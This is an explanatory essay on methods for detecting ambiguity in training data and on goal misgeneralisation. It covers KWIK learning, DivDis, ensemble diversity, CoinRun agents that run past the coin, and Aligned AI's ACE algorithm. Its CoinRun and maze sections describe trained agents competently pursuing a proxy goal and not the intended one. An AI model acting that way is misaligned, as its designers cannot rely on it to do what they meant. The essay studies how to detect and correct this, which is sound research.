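In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term **inductive ambiguity identification** for the problem of building a system that detects when its training data leave the answer to a new case largely undetermined, and asks a person only then. They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that it had learned to detect brightness, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days.

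The story may be a fable, and its details vary between tellings, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. A classifier learned to identify types of bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. His team had made the slides for each type on a different day, and the classifier could tell the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

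A person who looked at the tank photographs might notice both patterns and ask which one mattered, which is different from asking where the boundary of a single concept lies. *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical system that has settled on brightness and shows its user random pixel patterns at various intermediate light levels. The user answers "not a tank" each time, and the system learns a very exact threshold for the wrong property.

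For the same reason, a single network's confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows this with a simple classifier and two features, one that always determines the label and one that is merely correlated with it in the training data. The classifier was highly confident across a large region where it was wrong. A system that asks only about cases it is unsure of would never ask about that region. Likewise, a network that identifies cows by the grass around them may be very confident that the dog on the lawn is a cow.

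### A learner that can decline to answer

Taylor and her colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a solution in *active learning*, in which a system chooses the examples that people label. They were particularly interested in a version called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. Taylor described it as a game in a talk reproduced in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017).

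1. The learner starts with a set *H* of candidate rules. One of them, *h*\*, is correct.
2. A new input *x* arrives. The correct answer *h*\*(*x*) is a probability, such as the probability that a person would label the picture "cat".
3. The learner may give an answer. If it is wrong by more than a small amount ε, the learner loses the game.
4. Alternatively, the learner may output ⊥, which means "ambiguous". It then sees a person's label for *x* and can drop candidates that fit the labels badly.

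The learner aims never to lose and to output ⊥ only a limited number of times. To do this, it answers only when all the candidates that still fit give nearly the same answer. This works if *H* is a small finite set or a simple family of linear rules, but nobody had an efficient method for anything as complex as a neural network.

In the earlier example with four yes-or-no features, the number of questions a learner has to ask depends on which candidate rules it keeps. If it keeps all 256 rules that fit the training labels, it has to ask about each of the eight unlabelled inputs, because an answer about one gives it no information about the rest. It then avoids mistakes only by never generalising. If it keeps only "hoofed" and "on grass", it needs to ask just once.

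The guarantee depends on the correct rule being in *H*, an assumption called *realizability*. Suppose the correct rule is "hoofed *and* on grass", which the shorter list leaves out. The learner asks about a hoofed animal off grass, gets the answer "no", and drops "hoofed". It then wrongly answers "yes" for everything on grass that isn't hoofed, without asking again.

Taylor and colleagues considered this assumption far too strong for systems that operate in the real world. An existing variant relaxed it, but the number of labels it needed could grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. In her talk, Taylor proposed a weaker condition called a *grain of truth*. If *P*(*f*) is the probability that a rule *f* would have under an ideal prior, and *Q*(*f*) is the system's own prior, the condition is

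*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*.

With *k* = 100, for instance, a rule that should have a probability of 20 per cent must get at least 0.2 per cent. The system's prior can be badly wrong as long as it doesn't understate the probability of any plausible rule by more than a factor of *k*. Taylor reported promising early results for some kinds of learning, but the work was unfinished.

### Concept extrapolation

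Armstrong and Gorman reached a similar approach starting from model splintering, the breakdown of concepts in a new model of the world. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define **concept extrapolation** as extending a concept to a new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They call this *value extrapolation* when the concept is a goal or a value.

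Their main example is death. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unconsciousness and brain decay. Surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police system that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. In response, people now generally define death as brain death, and they might have to change the definition again if doctors learned to repair brains.

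Preserving as much of a concept's meaning as possible doesn't always lead to a single extension. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that some concepts have one successor and others have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot things feel. An algorithm must therefore be able to return more than one candidate.

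### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) describe such an algorithm for neural networks, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. The developers also have unlabelled photographs from the conditions in which they will use the network, and some of these show cows on sand or camels on grass.

1. *Build a network with several heads.* The heads share most of the network, but each has its own output. Lee and colleagues usually used two.
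2. *Fit the labels.* Training pushes every head towards the correct answers on the labelled photographs.
3. *Drive the heads apart.* At the same time, training penalises the heads if their answers on the unlabelled photographs are statistically related.
4. *Ask.* The algorithm ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the few at the top.
5. *Choose.* The developers keep the head that gets the most of these right.

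If *fᵢ* is head *i*, training minimises

Σᵢ *L*_label(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ_{*i*≠*j*} *L*_MI(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σᵢ *L*_reg(*fᵢ*),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. *L*_label is the usual log loss on the labelled photographs. *L*_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled ones, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

*L*_MI = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

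Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of photographs for which one head outputs *a* and the other outputs *b*, and the sum covers all pairs of outputs. The table gives the result for some possible pairs of heads, when half the unlabelled photographs show cows and half show grass.

| Pair of heads | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | Disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that follow the animal | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
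| One that follows the animal and one that always says the opposite | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Animal and background, which conflict in half the photographs | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Animal and background, which conflict in a tenth of them | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.37 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement. A head that always contradicts another maximizes disagreement but uses the same feature. A head that called every new photograph a cow would also escape the penalty, since its answers would give no information about another head's answers. *L*_reg discourages this by keeping the share of each answer close to an expected share, such as its share in the labelled data.

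The last row shows a weakness when conflicts are rare. Even the pair of heads the developers want then incurs a penalty, and training can reduce it by making the heads disagree about some ordinary photographs as well. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods in this family are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

### Results and a competing method

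Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of the Waterbirds pictures in which every water bird in the labelled set was over water and every land bird was over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while two networks trained separately scored 34.8 per cent. Using the extra labels to choose between the two networks raised their score only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both had learned much the same rule.

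With four labelled pictures from the new conditions, DivDis beat two methods that retrained a network on 128. On tumour slides from a hospital absent from the labelled data, it reached 90.4 per cent, compared with 86.7 for the best of five other methods. It did less well on the ordinary version of CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, where some labelled examples already break the correlation. When the researchers tuned DivDis and a competing method for their score on the worst group, DivDis scored 55.0 per cent and the other method 81.1.

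Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had already tried to produce diverse candidates without any unlabelled data from new conditions. They trained many classifiers at once on the same examples and compared their *input gradients*, which show how each classifier's main score would change if its input changed slightly. A penalty made these gradients less alike:

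Σᵢ *L*_label(*gᵢ*) + λ Σ_{*i*≠*j*} Σₖ ∇*gᵢ*(*xₖ*) · ∇*gⱼ*(*xₖ*).

The classifiers have to give the same answers on the training examples *xₖ*, but their scores can change in different directions around those examples, so their answers tend to diverge on inputs further away.

They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. The table shows the best model's accuracy when only one of the four pictures still predicted the label. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column shows the accuracy of models trained on collages where only that picture predicted the label.

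| Informative picture | Best of 32 ordinary models | Best of 96 diverse models | Trained for that picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| House number | 50.0 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Item of clothing | 51.2 | 71.7 | 77.4 |
| Photograph of an object | 50.1 | 61.7 | 68.7 |

The ordinary models differed only in their random seeds, and all relied on the digit. The penalty produced models that used the other pictures too. However, the researchers used labels from the test conditions to find the best models. Teney and colleagues stress that some such information is necessary, and that their method only postpones the need for it until after training. They also do not guarantee that the collection will contain a suitable model. With too few models, a single model may combine several features, and with too many, each may capture only part of the intended rule.

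Lee and colleagues tried their own version of this method on the altered Waterbirds pictures, and it scored 33.4 per cent. But they gave every method only two candidates, which is a hard test for this one because Teney and colleagues found it worked best with dozens. DivDis has an advantage because its unlabelled photographs show which disagreements will matter. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) uses new data in a similar way, while *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to encourage disagreement without a separate set of new examples.

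### The agent that ran past the coin

The same approach applies to rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran right, generally ignoring it. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports the same result from a replication.

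This differs from plain incompetence. An agent that falls into lava on an unfamiliar level has lost its skill, but these agents kept their skill and used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**. Armstrong and colleagues give a formal definition in *CoinRun*. Let *R* be the intended reward, *E* the training levels and *E*′ the new ones. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and π_R is the policy that earns the most reward on average under *R*. An agent with policy π misgeneralises its goal if there is some other reward *R*′ such that

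- on *E*, π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R;
- on *E*′, π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R.

In CoinRun, *R* rewards getting the coin and *R*′ rewards reaching the right-hand end.

The definition needs some limit on what counts as *R*′. An agent that gets the coin in training and then jumps into lava on every new level fits the reward "coins on the old levels, lava on the new ones", which is as contrived as grue. Langosco and colleagues' own definition deals with this by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

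*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), and

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

In the first explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward *R*, and in the second it is following some fixed pattern of behaviour *d* without a goal. The weights η are the prior plausibilities of each reward or pattern. The agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average, its paths are more probable under the first explanation. A contrived reward can have a very low weight, but somebody has to choose the weights.

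Even a natural description of the agents' goal, such as "move right", needs testing. The training levels ended at a wall beside the coin, so the agents might have been heading for a tall wall instead. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right".

They also trained an agent in mazes where it earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. After they excluded trials where the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They call this misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designer had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same training rewards would have produced the intended behaviour.

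Placing the coin at random in some training levels reduces the problem, and doing so in even 2 per cent of levels had a large effect. But designers can do this only if they have thought to separate the coin from the end of the level and can supply the correct reward once the two are separated.

### Choosing between two rewards

Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope without any rewards from the new levels. They used their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE:

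1. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, recording which situations earned a reward.
2. The agent explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from the first 50 time steps.
3. ACE compared these images with the old ones and produced two reward functions that fitted the old rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
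4. A person looked at one picture that scored highly under each function and chose the picture that showed success.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on new levels, using the chosen function to calculate its own rewards.

A "prudent" version skipped the person's choice and maximised the average of the two functions.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always going right |
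|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent after a person's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's small advantage over a policy of always moving right may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, whereas the ACE agent went back for the coin. This difference is better evidence of a changed goal than the scores alone.

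The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it also had extra practice on levels of the new type. This practice was very short compared with the original 200 million steps of training, but a comparison with an agent that had practised on those levels under the "go right" reward would have shown whether it mattered.

Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but the 71.70 per cent result also required a person to make one yes-or-no choice, which supplied the information missing from the old rewards.

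The 2023 paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it finds the two functions, so other researchers could not have rebuilt it from that description. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI, had applied for a patent. Armstrong told Kahn that the agent made good progress even with half of the 50 new levels. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which addresses *complete* correlations, those that no labelled example breaks, by learning a set of concepts instead of one.

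The company also tried ACE on pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face had a blue one. Networks usually learn such colours far more easily than expressions, a case of the simplicity bias described earlier. ACE still produced one classifier for the expression and another for the colour. A person then had to choose between them, because either could have been the intended one.

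### Acting before anyone answers

A system may have to act when nobody is available to ask. In that case, the prudent agent aimed for the average of its candidate rewards. This works well in CoinRun because an agent can usually both get the coin and reach the end of the level.

It works less well when the candidates compete for resources. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two possible goals, and each hour yields 1.1 units of value under one candidate or 1 unit under the other. The average is highest if the agent spends all 100 hours on the first goal, which leaves nothing for the other. In the interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the values instead. If the agent spends *a* hours on the first goal, it then maximises

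ln(1.1*a*) + ln(100 − *a*),

which is highest at *a* = 50. Each extra hour on one goal adds less than the hour before, so the agent never abandons either of them.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that candidates can be direct opposites. One candidate might be that a person wants a high bank balance, and another that they want a high balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Past that length, any gain under one candidate is an equal loss under the other, so their average is the same whatever the system does. Armstrong conceded that cautious combination doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. He replied that a system should ignore reversals of this kind, as we ignore grue, unless something in the person's behaviour suggests one.

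That advice is sensible, but it requires somebody or something to have already removed the absurd candidates. Caution also doesn't help if the right candidate is missing from the list. If ACE had proposed only "reach the right-hand end" and "reach the tall wall", the prudent agent would have pursued both and run past the coin.

### Rivals that stay hidden

DivDis can find rival rules only if they disagree on its unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues define two rules as equivalent if they give the same answers on every unlabelled example. If the unlabelled photographs show cows on beaches but no horses, a head for cows and a head for hoofed mammals count as the same candidate, so there is no disagreement to prompt a question about horses.

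Armstrong gives a simple example in the interview. Each training picture contains one digit above another, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve in either digit predicts the label just as well. If the new, unlabelled pictures put a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits predict different labels, but if they join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, the left and right halves do. The unlabelled pictures therefore determine which of the many possible candidates an algorithm will consider.

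Some candidates differ in ways that the input doesn't show. For example, no number of new pictures would distinguish the rubes that contain palladium from the red cubes that contain vanadium.

The person's answer also has limits, because it is only one more labelled example. Labelling a cow on a beach "cow" rules out "thing on grass" but not "hoofed mammal" or "cow-looking thing". In CoinRun, choosing the picture with the coin rules out "reach the right-hand end" but not "touch something round and yellow". One answer was enough there only because ACE had already reduced the candidates to two.

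A person who has to choose between two candidates may also pick the better of two wrong ones. In the example with four features, someone who meant "hoofed and on grass" would have rejected "hoofed" and so left the learner with "on grass". Developers can reduce this risk by allowing the answer "neither" and by testing the chosen rule on more cases.

### Methods that do not ask

Other recent methods are designed to avoid the question. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concerns agents that can train on a very wide range of levels. An agent's *regret* on a level is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Training to reduce the largest regret gives more weight to levels where the agent does badly, such as those where it runs past the coin. The designers don't have to guess the unwanted goal in advance, but they need some levels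 where the two goals lead to different behavior, and a reward that is reliable on those levels. The paper acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) relies on what a language model learned before fine-tuning. Suppose every example of some task is written in the voice of a particular character. The task and the voice were unrelated in the model's earlier training, so the voice is less expected than the task and produces a larger gradient. The method uses this difference to identify the voice as the unwanted part.

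This is a reasonable guess when developers care about the task and included the voice by accident. But other developers might use the same examples to teach a model the voice, with the task as filler. The model would predict the voice just as poorly, and the method would remove what they wanted it to learn.
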